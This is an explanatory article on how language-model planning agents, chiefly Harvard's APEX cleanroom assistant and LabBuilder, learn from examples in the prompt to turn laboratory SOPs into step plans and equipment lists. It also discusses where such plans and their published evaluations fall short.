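# How language models learn laboratory procedures from examples in the prompt and turn them into step plans

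## Laboratory procedures, planning agents and learning from the prompt

A planning agent is a language model set up to turn a goal or a written procedure into an ordered plan for people or machines to carry out. In a laboratory, the procedure might be the instructions for coating a silicon wafer, and the plan is a numbered list of steps with the equipment and materials they need. A technician follows the plan, or software passes its steps to a robot, so a step missing from the plan will probably be skipped in the laboratory too, unless someone there knows to add it.

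One way to get step plans from a language model is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for the planning agent in APEX, a Harvard assistant for people working in a cleanroom (a room with filtered air for making chips and other tiny devices).

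### What laboratories write down

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a laboratory's approved written instructions for one routine task, such as running a particular machine. US laboratories must include SOPs for each activity involving hazardous chemicals in their safety plans, according to *Laboratory Safety Chemical Hygiene Plan (CHP)*, a 2011 fact sheet from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator.

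As for what goes in one, the University of Washington's *SOP Required Elements*, a checklist from 2018, has eight entries:

- the process or experiment, in enough detail that nobody can mistake what the SOP applies to
- every hazardous chemical or class of chemicals, from raw stock to waste
- personal protective equipment (PPE), such as gloves and goggles
- fume hoods and other ventilation or engineering controls
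- special handling and storage
- spills and accidents
- waste disposal
- precautions for work with animals, where there is any

Particularly hazardous substances add three more: training and approval before anyone starts, decontamination, and a designated area and equipment.

Some of these entries involve timing as well as equipment. The SOP should state which protective items people need at which stages, and that someone must check the ventilation before use. A plan that includes "gloves" in its equipment list but not in its steps leaves out when to wear them.

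The Washington list covers only safety, not the steps themselves. In its guidance on writing SOPs, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) recommends including all pertinent steps in order and a list of equipment and supplies. Warnings about injury and cautions about damaged equipment or spoiled samples should appear twice, once near the front and again at the steps where they matter. The SOP should be written for someone who has limited experience with the procedure but a basic understanding of it, and who is working unsupervised. EPA also finds it especially helpful for someone other than the writer to test the draft.

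A protocol is the written procedure for a whole experiment or device, and may combine several SOPs. In APEX, a protocol consists of ordered phases, each made up of one or more SOPs, such as the one for spin-coating (spreading a liquid over a wafer by spinning it).

Protocols in research papers tend to be much less detailed than SOPs. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They could not write a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone. Seventeen experiments needed few clarifications from the original researchers, 77 needed some, and 99 needed moderate to extreme help. Even one of the 17 lacked identifying details for its reagents and the density of its cells at a key moment. These were cancer papers from 2010 to 2012, and people attempting an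 exact repeat need more detail than most readers do, so the result may not hold in every field. But researchers from the natural sciences and engineering, interviewed for *What helps and hinders reproducible research?*, also described frequent gaps in published procedures, which they had to fill by trial and error.

Journals do not always ask authors to mark critical steps or include warnings. *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018) compared the instructions for authors from nine journals and protocol collections. Seven had nothing about marking critical steps, and five had nothing about cautions or warnings. Authors also save space by writing "as previously described" and citing an earlier paper. *Promoting reusable and open methods and protocols (PRO-MaP) can improve methodological reporting* (2024) urges them to do this responsibly.

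Graphene researchers have drawn up a template for recording small steps, conditions and common problems, which they hope will capture what colleagues normally pass on by word of mouth. Two researchers who use the template estimate that each procedure takes them a full day to write, according to the news feature *These Graphene Experts Are Trying to Close the Reproducibility Gap*.

### What one instruction leaves out

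*Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (Shi, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example instruction "Split the mixture equally into 2 separate 50 mL round-bottom flasks". A trained chemist does this almost without thinking, and fills in a surprising number of details that the instruction leaves out.

The instruction to divide the mixture between two round-bottom flasks gives no volume. If earlier steps added 35 mL of water and then 25 mL, the chemist has 60 mL to divide and measures 30 mL into each flask. The instruction doesn't name a measuring tool either, but a graduated cylinder would be the usual choice. Round-bottom flasks fall over on a flat bench, so the chemist needs two supports ready before pouring. If the mixture has settled, the chemist must stir it first so that both halves have the same contents. The flasks should be clean and empty. The chemist will have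 to do the next step in the protocol twice, once for each flask.

Several of these are preconditions, states that must hold before a step is safe or possible. For example, a flask must be empty and supported before pouring.

A machine that executes commands literally has none of this knowledge. Shi and colleagues distinguish values given by a conventional name from values that are missing. "Room temperature" is the first kind, and an engineer can replace it with 20–25 °C. "Centrifuge the sample after adding the enzyme" gives no speed or duration, and a machine without a model of what centrifuging requires cannot detect the omission. Capacity problems are even harder to detect. A 50 mL flask can hold an addition of 35 mL or 25 mL but not both, so checking each step separately will not reveal the overflow.

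Language models blur the contrast between a trained reader and a literal machine. Because they are trained on a great deal of scientific text, they can propose a plausible volume, tool or temperature where a protocol gives none. This is a large part of their appeal for turning protocols into steps, and later into device code. It is also a hazard, because a plausible value can be wrong for a particular laboratory. Lin and colleagues, for instance, give their planning agent the observed light output of one exposure machine in Harvard's cleanroom, which a model could hardly guess from general scientific text.

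### Vacuum chambers and protective equipment

Much cleanroom work happens inside a vacuum chamber, a sealed vessel connected through a valve to a pump. To pump the chamber down, an operator closes it and runs the pump, which removes gas until a gauge shows the low pressure the process needs. Pumping starts from atmospheric pressure, which at sea level is about 760 Torr, the unit used in Milne Publishing's open textbook *An Introduction to Vacuum Systems*.

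A vacuum check means confirming that the pressure has fallen below a set value before continuing. The term also covers checking that suction is holding a sample in place, for example on a spin coater.

To vent the chamber after a pump-down, the operator shuts the valve to the pump and lets gas in until the chamber reaches atmospheric pressure and can be opened. A teaching module from the University of Maryland uses nitrogen at very slightly above atmospheric pressure, which keeps room air out when the lid comes off, and recommends starting slowly to stir up fewer particles. Until the chamber is vented, the atmosphere presses on a lid 17 cm across with a force of roughly 2,300 newtons, the weight of about 230 kg.

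PPE is equipment that people wear to reduce their exposure to hazards. OSHA's *Personal Protective Equipment* lists gloves, safety glasses and respirators among its examples. The CDC, the US public health agency, ranks PPE last of five levels of hazard control, for use when measures such as ventilation and safer working practices are not feasible or not enough. The CDC also notes that PPE works only when workers use it correctly and consistently.

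### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or documents in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) describe models picking up patterns this way even when the patterns were absent from their training data, and say the mechanism is still largely unknown. For a planning agent, a typical example is a standard operating procedure (SOP) paired with the plan an expert would want for it. The model then receives a new SOP and writes a plan for it.

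Papers define "in-context learning" differently. *Nested Learning* (2025) returns to the original 2020 definition, which covers written instructions as well as examples. *CL-bench* (2026) limits the term to learning task patterns from examples, and uses "context learning" for acquiring new knowledge from documents in the prompt. The broad sense is more convenient for laboratory planning, since a prompt often holds both examples and documents. The distinction still matters, because a plan can match the expert's format exactly and get the procedure wrong. An example about spin-coating can show a model how long each written step should be and how to number it, but the pressure at which a different machine is ready to run has to come from the new SOP.

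The main alternative to putting examples in the prompt is to train the model on protocols. Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, stores what the model learns in its weights. In-context learning instead makes the evidence available at the moment of decision, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put it in *In-Context Learning for Robots*. Fine-tuning needs more examples; *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) says it usually takes hundreds to thousands to generalize well. Fine-tuned models can also generalize oddly. For example, a model trained on the statement that B's mother is A may fail to answer who A's son is. But once a model has been fine-tuned, the examples don't have to be included in every prompt, where space is limited.

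In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, which the model can then use through in-context learning. *Context-CoT* (2026) treats retrieval as a way of providing new, task-specific information, and stresses that researchers have largely overlooked the separate matter of models' ability to use it. Lin and colleagues suggest both fine-tuning and retrieval as ways around the limited size of APEX's prompt.

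### Four questions about a plan

Readers can check whether any plan produced this way is complete (has every step and item the work needs), whether its steps are in the right order, whether the person or device responsible for each step can carry it out as written, and whether the plan is safe.

Automated planning research has a compact way to describe how steps depend on each other. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), an action has a name, preconditions and effects, and the state of the world is a set of facts. An action $a$ is possible in state $s$ when all its preconditions are among those facts, $\text{pre}_a \subseteq s$. Performing it changes only the facts listed in its effects. A plan solves the problem if its actions, performed in order, lead from the initial state to the goal.

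A critical step is one that establishes a precondition of a later step. For example, venting a vacuum chamber is a critical step because it equalizes the pressure inside and outside, which must match before the chamber is opened. The EPA and many journals use the phrase more loosely, for any step that needs special care. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the narrower idea when they deliberately damage protocols by deleting an operation that sets up the state a later step assumes.

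The same machinery defines executability precisely. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which concerns software agents that call tools, counts the first part of a plan as executable if every action in it succeeds in the state left by earlier actions. The test replays the plan and stops at the first failure. It does not check whether the plan matches a reference answer, because the steps of many tasks can be done in several orders. For example, a chemist may label the two flasks before or after fetching the measuring cylinder.

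A plan can include every step but put them in the wrong order, for example by venting the chamber after opening it. Such a plan would get full marks if it were scored only by counting matching steps. People also make ordering mistakes, even with complete instructions. When Lin and colleagues gave inexperienced users only the manual for an etching machine, some did the steps in the wrong order.

A plan can have every step in the right order and still not be executable. For example, atmospheric pressure in Salt Lake City is only about 640 Torr, so a step to let in room air until the gauge reads 760 Torr can never be completed there.

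A plan can also run without errors and still be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that valid code can carry out a scientifically invalid experiment. If the plan omits stirring the mixture before splitting it, every later step still works, but the two flasks hold different things, which may come to light only in the results, if at all. Huang and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics, where a robot moves an object to the correct destination but ignores an instruction to hold it by the handle.

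Safety is the easiest of the four to miss. Shi and colleagues point out that an instruction to heat a mixture to 70 °C is valid whatever the mixture contains, but following it may be routine or dangerous depending on the contents. An operator will notice a missing vent step when the lid won't move, but no later step physically depends on gloves, so a replay of the plan will run to the end without them unless someone has written "gloves on" as a precondition. A missing vacuum check falls between these two cases. The check doesn't change the pressure, so the plan works without it whenever the pump works.

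Measuring a plan's completeness also requires choosing what to compare it with. The Washington checklist is for reviewing SOPs already in use, and its instructions are to add whatever is missing. If a laboratory's SOP omits eye protection because everyone there already wears it, a model can reproduce every step of that SOP and still produce a plan that is unsafe for a newcomer.

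## How the APEX planning agent builds a plan from example pairs

Jia Liu and Na Li, two of the Harvard professors behind APEX, also lead a wider initiative called APEX+, which began on 18 November 2024 according to the Jia Liu Group. Harvard SEAS's announcement, *New Initiative Aims to Develop AI for Science and Research*, says that AI systems still needed very specific workflows and clearly defined sequences. Liu and Li therefore prefer to combine several specialized parts, much as a scientist moves between tools during an analysis, rather than give a whole experiment to one large model.

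APEX has four such parts, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The planning agent writes the list of steps.
- The context agent describes what the user's headset camera sees.
- The step-tracking agent works out which step the user has reached.
- The analysis agent compares the user's actions with that step, warns about errors and keeps a log.

The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which show live video of the cleanroom with instructions laid over it. The planning agent writes its list before the user starts a procedure, and the other three agents work from that list until the procedure ends.

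### From a goal to a set of SOPs

Planning begins with a goal, such as a device the user wants to make. In the first version of APEX, from November 2025, the planning agent has a store of expert-written SOPs. It chooses the ones the goal requires and puts them in order. If nothing in the store fits, it searches online.

The order of the SOPs matters, like the order of steps within one, because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, to pattern a wafer by photolithography, the user coats it with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist, exposes it to light in the shape of the pattern, and then develops it, which washes away part of the resist. Each of these can be its own SOP.

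A procedure found online is a weaker starting point than a stored SOP. Experts wrote the stored SOPs for this kind of cleanroom work, but an online procedure may describe a different machine. Lin and colleagues say that published protocols often transfer poorly between materials, tools and facilities.

The planning agent then writes two documents for each SOP. The experiment plan lists the steps in order, along with the equipment and materials. The step-tracking plan repeats the steps and adds settings for the step-tracking agent.

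The prompt includes example pairs to show the model what these plans should look like. Each pair contains an SOP and the expert's plan for it. The published pairs cover reactive ion etching and spin-coating.

### The etching example

Reactive ion etching (RIE) uses an electrically excited gas in a vacuum chamber to remove material from a wafer. The example divides a run into eight steps, from venting to pump-down.

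In the venting step, the operator lets gas into the chamber until the pressure reaches about 738,000 millitorr (mTorr), or 738 Torr, which is about 3% below standard atmospheric pressure at sea level. This is probably the reading on this particular machine's gauge when the chamber has reached room pressure. A language model could supply the textbook value of 760 Torr from general knowledge, but someone who has watched the gauge has to supply the machine's actual reading.

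Venting comes first because the chamber is under vacuum when the user arrives. The last step, pumping down, leaves it under vacuum for the next run, which a different user may do on a different day. If someone skips the final pump-down, their own wafer is unaffected, so they may never notice.

Between those two steps, the pump must bring the chamber below 100 mTorr before etching. That is less than one seven-thousandth of the pressure after venting. Including the number makes the step a vacuum check as well as an instruction to run the pump, because the operator has to read the gauge, not just press a button, to complete it.

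The etch runs at 50 W for 30 s. The wattage is the radio-frequency power that excites the gas, and together with the time it affects how much material is removed. The operator enters both values into the machine, but has to wait for the pressures. In a log from one RIE run, entering the time is part of step 4, halfway through the list, and the user began entering it 1 minute 21 seconds into the recording.

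The later agents also need these numbers. In one demonstration, a user entered 100 W for 10 s, and APEX displayed a warning that the run required 50 W for 30 s. The user's settings might be right for another wafer, but APEX could identify them as an error because the procedure it was following gave the correct values. If the planning agent had shortened the step to "set the etching parameters", the analysis agent would have had nothing to compare the entry with.

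### The spin-coating example

To spin-coat a wafer, the user sets the machine's parameters, dispenses photoresist onto the wafer, spins the wafer and bakes the coating. In their step-tracking tests, Lin and colleagues divide this procedure into seven steps, RIE into eight and photolithography into six.

The spin-coating example has fewer steps than the RIE example, but the user handles more equipment and materials. The timer is the only setting that varies. The two examples cover rather different kinds of work, because an RIE plan depends heavily on pressures and machine settings, while a spin-coating plan depends more on handling several objects in the right order.

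During spin-coating, a vacuum holds the wafer on a small platform called a chuck. In another demonstration, the spin coater reported a vacuum fault, and APEX guided the user through resetting the machine, removing the wafer, repositioning the chuck and resuming the process. These steps aren't part of a normal run, so they don't belong in the main list. APEX stores past errors, along with what the operator did and the state of the equipment, and retrieves the expert's solution when a similar error occurs.

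### Examples for step tracking

A second set of examples in the prompt shows the planning agent how to choose settings for the step-tracking agent. In the first version, each example consists of three numbers and a written reason for them.

For spin-coating, the numbers are 2, 5 and 0.6. The first two concern the tracker's memory and timing. The third is a confidence threshold that sets when APEX asks the user to clarify what is happening. According to the written reason, spin-coating needs less memory because it has fewer steps and only one variable setting. Its threshold is lower than in the RIE example because it involves more equipment and materials, which makes the tracker's predictions less reliable.

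A low threshold for spin-coating makes sense if APEX asks the user for help whenever the tracker's confidence falls below it. Tracking is unreliable during spin-coating, so confidence would often be low. With a high threshold, APEX would interrupt the user repeatedly, possibly while there is wet photoresist on the wafer. The drawback of a low threshold is that APEX stays silent in some cases where it has lost track.

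The model can generalize from the written reasons. Given a ten-step procedure with four variable settings, it could infer that the tracker needs more memory than in either example. Without the reasons, it would have only a few sets of numbers to copy or average.

### Why later agents can't change the steps

Once the planning agent has written the list, the agents downstream of it may not add or remove steps.

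Such a rule is useful because the four agents share information by step number. If the tracker places the user at step 5, the analysis agent looks up what should happen in step 5. If an agent inserted a step, every later number would shift, and the other agents would start comparing the user's actions with the wrong instructions. The agents would also have trouble switching to the same revised list during a run, because they don't wait for each other to finish every update, since waiting would slow the guidance down. A fixed list also prevents a model from making up a step while someone is at the machine.

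The drawback is that any step the planning agent omits is missing for the rest of the system too. Suppose the RIE plan left out pumping below 100 mTorr, but a careful user still closes the chamber, starts the pump and watches the gauge. The context agent can describe this accurately, because its instructions are to report what is visible and not to guess what the user intends. The tracker then has to match the description to one of the remaining seven steps. It first takes the step it last predicted, names three sub-actions that step requires, and checks for evidence of each. It moves on if it finds all three, and otherwise keeps the user at that step. Watching the gauge would either count towards a neighbouring step or not be counted at all.

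A less careful user would go straight from loading the wafer to setting the power. This case is more worrying because the user's actions match the plan, so the analysis agent detects no difference when it compares them.

APEX may still partly make up for the missing check. The tracker works out the three sub-actions for each step itself, so for "start etching" it might include "confirm the chamber is at low pressure", which would restore part of the check without changing the list. The analysis agent is also prompted to report potentially unsafe behaviour as well as departures from the plan, so it may warn the user from general knowledge. But that warning depends on the model noticing the problem in a video frame, whereas a written step is shown to every user on every run.

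The published error tests don't cover this situation, because in all of them the list of steps is correct and the user doesn't follow it. Lin and colleagues tested four kinds of mistake in the RIE procedure: opening the chamber too early, entering the wrong etching parameters, starting the etch before finishing the setup, and ending the etch too soon.

### The revised version

Lin and colleagues later revised the system and gave the planning agent a larger role. They moved it to a preview release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and run the other three agents on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The context agent has to keep up with the headset's video, but the planning agent runs before the procedure starts, so a minute's delay does no harm. They set the temperature of all four models to 0, so each model picks its most probable next word instead of sampling among likely ones. This makes plans more repeatable,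 but a model can still omit the same step every time.

Planning now has two levels. Before entering the cleanroom, the user writes a protocol with the planning agent over several rounds. The user describes the device's requirements and can add published protocols or photographs of the setup. The protocol consists of phases, such as exposing the whole wafer to ultraviolet light or laying down a sacrificial layer, which later dissolves to free the device above it. The planning agent then divides each phase into SOPs, and each SOP into steps with specific parameters. It can adapt an SOP from the store, now called the SOP atlas, or write a new one.

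In the first version, the agent could drop a step when it turned an SOP into a plan. In the revised version, it can also leave out a whole phase or write a new SOP that lacks a step an expert would have included. But the user reads and comments on the protocol over several rounds before any of it reaches the cleanroom, and may catch the omission.

The planning agent also receives two kinds of knowledge that no general SOP contains. The first is what APEX has learned from earlier runs, for example that users typically bake devices containing PDMS, a silicone rubber, at about 70 °C. The second is the current state of the cleanroom, including the exposure machine's light output, a dose rate of 89 millijoules per square centimetre per second at one wavelength. The agent needs this because recipes specify a total dose of light, while the operator sets a time:

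$$\text{exposure time} = \frac{\text{required dose}}{\text{dose rate}}$$

If a photoresist needed 178 mJ/cm² at that wavelength, the exposure would take 2 seconds. If the lamp then dimmed to 80 mJ/cm² per second and nobody updated the figure, the same 2 seconds would deliver only 160 mJ/cm², about 10% too little, though the plan would still look complete and precise. For now, APEX gets information about the state of the room through the goggles, so users have to go and look at the machines. Lin and colleagues suggest connecting the instruments to a network so that they report their own status.

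The revised step-tracking plan also changes the tracking settings. It specifies a memory size and a prediction interval, both counted in video frames, and drops the confidence threshold. The memory size sets how many recent scene descriptions the tracker keeps, and the interval sets how many frames pass between predictions. The tracker still outputs its three most probable steps, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

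Finally, the revised system can change a protocol in response to what happens in the cleanroom. Lin and colleagues tried this on a brain probe a few micrometres thick, made with SEBS, a soft rubbery plastic. The planning agent recognized that spin-coating a second layer of SEBS would dissolve the first, so it planned to make the top layer separately, float it free and transfer it onto the device. The loose film proved hard to transfer, so APEX revised the procedure to carry the film on PDMS.

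That is compatible with the fixed list if such changes go back through the planning agent, which in the revised version also takes in observations from fabrication. The tracker and the context agent still can't edit anything themselves. It also took a visible failure to prompt the change. People notice when a film won't transfer, but a run that works despite a missing check doesn't prompt APEX to revise the plan.

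### What the tests leave unmeasured

Lin and colleagues tested what they call APEX's perception (describing video frames and recognizing equipment), reasoning (identifying the current step) and action (catching errors and guiding the user). In the main text of both versions, they don't report any scores for the planning agent's own plans, such as an expert's count of missing or misplaced steps. They also don't report a test with the example pairs removed from the prompt, so readers can't tell how much the pairs contribute compared with the stored SOPs or with what the model already knows.

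The comparisons with parts of APEX switched off don't show how much the planning agent contributes, because every partial version keeps it. The step-tracking and error tests used ordinary language models as baselines. These models had no planning agent, but Lin and colleagues gave them the complete list of SOP steps. None of these tests could penalize a plan for a missing step, because every system started with the right steps.

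Some indirect evidence suggests that the plans are usable. First-time users with APEX completed the RIE process in a single session at about the pace of an expert, while novices with only the equipment manual had not finished by then, and some had not started. A serious gap in the plan's working steps would probably have stopped the APEX users. But they also had live guidance, and a good SOP already existed for the procedure.

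The planning results in the revised version are mostly demonstrations. In one, APEX found a spin-coating speed and SEBS concentration for a target film thickness with 2 measurements, compared with 12 without it. The 12 came from an exhaustive sweep, and a person who interpolated between measurements might have needed fewer. This demonstration tests the choice of values for a step and doesn't show whether the list of steps is complete. The brain probe is more impressive as engineering, since soft rubbery materials rarely survive standard chip-making processes. But researchers wrote its protocol jointly with APEX, and no comparison group worked without APEX, so the result is weak evidence of what the planning agent would have produced alone.

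The choice of test procedures also makes the examples hard to judge. Lin and colleagues tested step tracking on RIE, spin-coating and photolithography, but the published example pairs already cover RIE and spin-coating. A planning agent with those pairs in its prompt could write the step lists for both largely by copying. Only photolithography would have required it to apply the examples to a new procedure.

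## How equipment and material lists are generated

The model can copy much of the equipment and material list in an APEX experiment plan from the SOP, so the list seems to be the easier half of the plan. But the example list for reactive ion etching (RIE) also includes items that are not in the SOP.

### What the prompt asks for

In the first version of APEX, Lin and colleagues instruct the planning agent to extract every instrument, tool, chemical and consumable that the SOP mentions and that may be visible to the user's headset camera. The visibility condition narrows the list considerably. For example, an etching machine depends on a vacuum pump, but the pump doesn't belong on the list if it stands in a service area behind the wall. Because the list can leave out necessary equipment, it isn't suitable as a checklist for gathering supplies.

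An instruction to list equipment and materials doesn't specify how detailed the list should be or what to call each item. The model could treat the etching machine as one item, or list its chamber, gauge and control panel separately. It could write "tweezers" or a manufacturer's product name. The experts' lists in the example pairs show which choices to make, and the model writes its new list in the same style.

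The model produced the items on the RIE list in three ways. It took some directly from the steps. If a step reads "load the wafer into the chamber", the model only has to pick out "wafer" and "chamber", which takes little knowledge of etching.

Process gas is on the list because the SOP refers to an indicator light, from which the expert inferred that the machine uses process gas. To make the same inference for another machine, a model has to know what that machine's lights mean. The gas is usually invisible, so the camera can only pick up signs of it, such as the light.

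The etching example's equipment list includes tweezers, gloves and goggles, which come from general knowledge of cleanroom work, although the written instruction covers only what the SOP mentions. If a new SOP doesn't mention gloves, a model would leave them out if it followed the instruction strictly but add them if it followed the example. It might also copy the example too closely and list only "gloves" for a procedure with a hot oven, without specifying heat-resistant ones. It isn't clear which of these happens more often, because there are no published scores for the planning agent's own plans.

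Goggles also fit the "in view" condition poorly. A head-mounted camera can't capture the goggles its user is wearing, only goggles on a bench or a colleague. If no goggles appear in a frame, the user may or may not be wearing them, and the plan has no step for putting them on.

### A vocabulary for the camera

The context agent uses the list most. It receives each frame of headset video with the experiment plan, and returns the equipment and materials it identifies, a description of the surroundings and a summary of what the user is doing. Its instructions require it to use the list's exact name for each item.

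Consistent names matter because the step-tracking agent works from a series of these descriptions. If the same machine appeared as a "spin coater", a "spinner" and a "round metal device" in three consecutive descriptions, the agent would have to work out that they were all one machine before it could follow what the user was doing with it.

Suppose the list for cleaning a wafer leaves out the ultrasonic cleaner, a tank of liquid that loosens dirt with high-frequency sound. A metal tank still appears in the camera image, but the context agent has no approved name for it. The agent might skip the tank, call it a "water bath", or give it the name of something else on the list. The tracker may then find no evidence that the user has put the wafer in the ultrasonic cleaner and keep the user at the previous step, so the user would see guidance for something they had already done.

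An extra item on the list often does no harm because nothing in the room looks like it, but it becomes a problem when something does. For example, cleanrooms keep several clear solvents in similar squeeze bottles. If the list includes acetone but the procedure uses isopropanol, the context agent could label the isopropanol bottle "acetone", and the log would record a solvent that nobody used.

A correct list could cause a related mistake. If isopropanol is the only solvent on the list and the user picks up acetone by accident, the naming rule makes the context agent more likely to call it "isopropanol". The analysis agent would then find that the description matches the plan. A legible label on the bottle might prevent this, but Lin and colleagues don't describe a test of it.

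### The recognition test

Lin and colleagues tested equipment recognition on 90 headset images of six common cleanroom items, which a microfabrication expert collected under varied lighting and at varied operating speeds. APEX and four general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) described each image in six independent trials and were scored on whether their descriptions included the target item. APEX outperformed the other models by 23% on average and by 36% for the ultrasonic cleaner in the revised version, compared with 24% and 35% in the first version.

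Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful comparison of the four because the revised context agent runs on a preview release of the same model. A gap between the two would come mostly from the plan and instructions that APEX adds. However, the 23% and 36% figures compare APEX with the general models as a group.

Some of the gain may also come from vocabulary, not better recognition. A general model that calls the ultrasonic cleaner "a stainless steel tank with a control panel" describes it accurately but doesn't name it. APEX can more easily use the expected name if it is on its list. This helps APEX because its other agents need the name, but it is weaker evidence that APEX is better at recognizing equipment.

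The test may also penalize false sightings too little. If every image contained its target, a model could get full marks by naming all six items every time. The error bars are probably too narrow, because Lin and colleagues calculated them over all the results, including repeated trials on the same image. APEX's models run at a temperature of 0, so six trials on one image are likely to agree and add little new information.

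These results don't show whether the planning agent's lists are complete, because an expert, rather than the agent, chose the six items.

A separate test did score completeness, but for the context agent's descriptions. A fabrication expert, who didn't know which system had written each one, rated descriptions of frames from five procedures, including wafer cleaning and spin-coating, on a scale of 1 to 5. A description that omits one or two critical details gets a 2 for completeness, and one that lacks only one or two minor details gets a 4. The expert compared each description with the picture, so an item that the SOP requires but that isn't in the picture wouldn't count as missing.

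### A fixed inventory

*LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a short description of a chemistry experiment into a protocol, and then into a 3D laboratory layout for simulated robots. Unlike APEX's planning agent, which can put any name on a list, it is limited to an inventory of 176 reagents, instruments and pieces of room equipment, because the layout can only contain objects for which the system has a 3D model.

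Each entry has a standard name, a category, synonyms, a short description and dimensions. It also has nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the item is flammable, made of glass or a heat source. The entry for a test tube lists "culture tube" and "sample tube" as synonyms, so either term in a protocol leads to the same object.

To write a protocol, the language model receives the five most relevant fragments from a library of published experiments, along with a summary of the inventory that limits which names it may use. Software then checks the result:

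- Every item must match an inventory entry.
- Every step must have all its required fields.
- Every step must take place somewhere permitted and consistent with the safety rules.
- Every object or area in a safety constraint must exist.

The software also requires the protocol to start with preparing the reagents. Only protocols that pass go on to the layout stage.

These checks catch invented equipment and inconsistent names, which APEX's published design does not rule out. But they only test whether each listed item exists, so they can't detect items missing from the list. The protocol that Cao and colleagues print as an example lists five reagents and nine instruments, from a beaker to a liquid chromatograph. One step uses a saturated solution of sodium carbonate, but the list doesn't include the water needed to make it. The protocol's safety fields record a corrosive acid and a toxic,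 volatile solvent, but the list has no gloves or goggles, and the fume hood appears only as a location. Under the model's instructions, a protocol should also run from preparation to cleaning, but the example stops after the analysis.

A fixed inventory can cause omissions. If it doesn't list gloves, no protocol that includes them can pass. Cao and colleagues removed experiments from the library if the inventory couldn't support them, so their tests don't show what happens when a procedure needs something the inventory lacks.

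An item can match by name and still be unsuitable. The test tube's entry gives its height as about 2.4 mm, presumably because of a scaling error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that LabBuilder doesn't check specifications such as heating ranges or pipette volumes, so "pipette" passes whether the step needs 10 microlitres or 10 millilitres.

The LabBuilder evaluation shows how much a list can help when a model lays out the laboratory. Across 30 experiments, which needed about ten instruments and five reagents each on average, 83% of LabBuilder's layouts contained every required item. Without the structured protocol, only 30% did, even though those layouts contained more objects (about 28 on average, compared with 23). The model had added plausible laboratory equipment that the experiment didn't need.

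Another scene generator, Holodeck, benefited much less. Its layouts were complete in 70% of cases when it started from a plain description, and in 73% when it also received the protocol information, including the required items. So a program can omit items even when it has the full list. The score also measures completeness against the protocol's own list, so a layout without water loses no points if the protocol omits water too.

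### Scores for generated lists

Few published studies score generated reagent or equipment lists separately from the rest of a procedure. The largest set of scores comes from materials science. In *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract about 58,000 procedures for making inorganic materials from research papers. Each record lists the materials and equipment for the whole procedure and for each step. A second model rated the records from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, two of which concern these lists. The table gives average scores for six of the 35 methods.

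| Method | Materials | Equipment | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball milling | 3.27 | 3.93 | 637 |
| Spark plasma sintering | 3.01 | 3.87 | 194 |
| Lithographic patterning | 3.27 | 3.64 | 122 |
| Precipitation | 3.53 | 3.30 | 1,936 |
| Chemical bath deposition | 3.25 | 2.84 | 113 |
| Incipient wetness impregnation | 3.04 | 2.44 | 26 |

Equipment tends to score higher than materials when a particular machine defines the method, such as the mill in ball milling, and often scores lower in wet chemistry. One possible reason is that authors always name the mill but see no need to mention a beaker. Lithographic patterning, the closest of these to APEX's work, falls in the middle on equipment. Its records score 4.70 for following the required format, so the model is much better at following the format than at producing correct content.

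The scores depend on the judgment of the model that gave them, DeepSeek-V3.2. Lederbauer and colleagues compared its scores with those of eleven human experts on 80 procedures. Agreement was weak, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model scored about 0.45 points lower on average. In one case it gave 2.9 to a record that a human had scored 4.75, citing missing amounts and equipment that the paper never stated. A low equipment score can therefore result from a vague paper as well as a poor extraction.

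In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged a microscope and a detector because the record listed them as equipment for making the sample, when the researchers had used them to examine it. The human expert still gave the record 4.75. A microscope would be a sensible entry for a headset that has to name whatever is in the room.

Whether a list is correct depends on its purpose. Lederbauer and colleagues want a faithful record of the source, so their experts noted anything the model had made up. Adding tweezers, gloves and goggles to a procedure that doesn't mention them is an error by that standard, but they are part of the right answer in APEX's example list. A model could do well on one standard and badly on the other, so the scores in the table are weak evidence of how complete APEX's lists are.

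*Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. The model receives only a target material, a method and an application, and must predict the materials, equipment and procedure. The equipment rating measures whether the chosen items are suitable, so a short list of sensible instruments could score well even if it left out something essential.

That study also gives a reason to distrust automatic scores for equipment in particular. Eight experts rated 20 predictions and agreed with each other moderately well on equipment. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with those of a GPT-4o model and found a correlation of 0.75 for overall scores, 0.59 for materials and −0.25 for equipment. With only 20 predictions, the equipment correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall correlation doesn't show this problem because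 the overall score averages equipment with six other criteria.

Exact matching does not need a judge. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) uses it to score lists of starting materials. Seven models each receive 40 examples in the prompt and must predict the starting materials for 1,000 target combinations, without being told how many each one requires. A single missing or extra material makes a prediction wrong.

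Matching items by the text of their names works better for starting materials, which have standard chemical formulas, than for equipment, which has no standard names. Even names for chemicals vary between papers. One author writes "HA" and another writes out the formula for hydroxyapatite. When Lederbauer and colleagues matched materials between human and model records this way, they could link only 39 pairs of scores for one of their judges. Using a language model to recognize different names for the same material raised that to 75.

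## What examples and instructions in the prompt teach a model about a procedure

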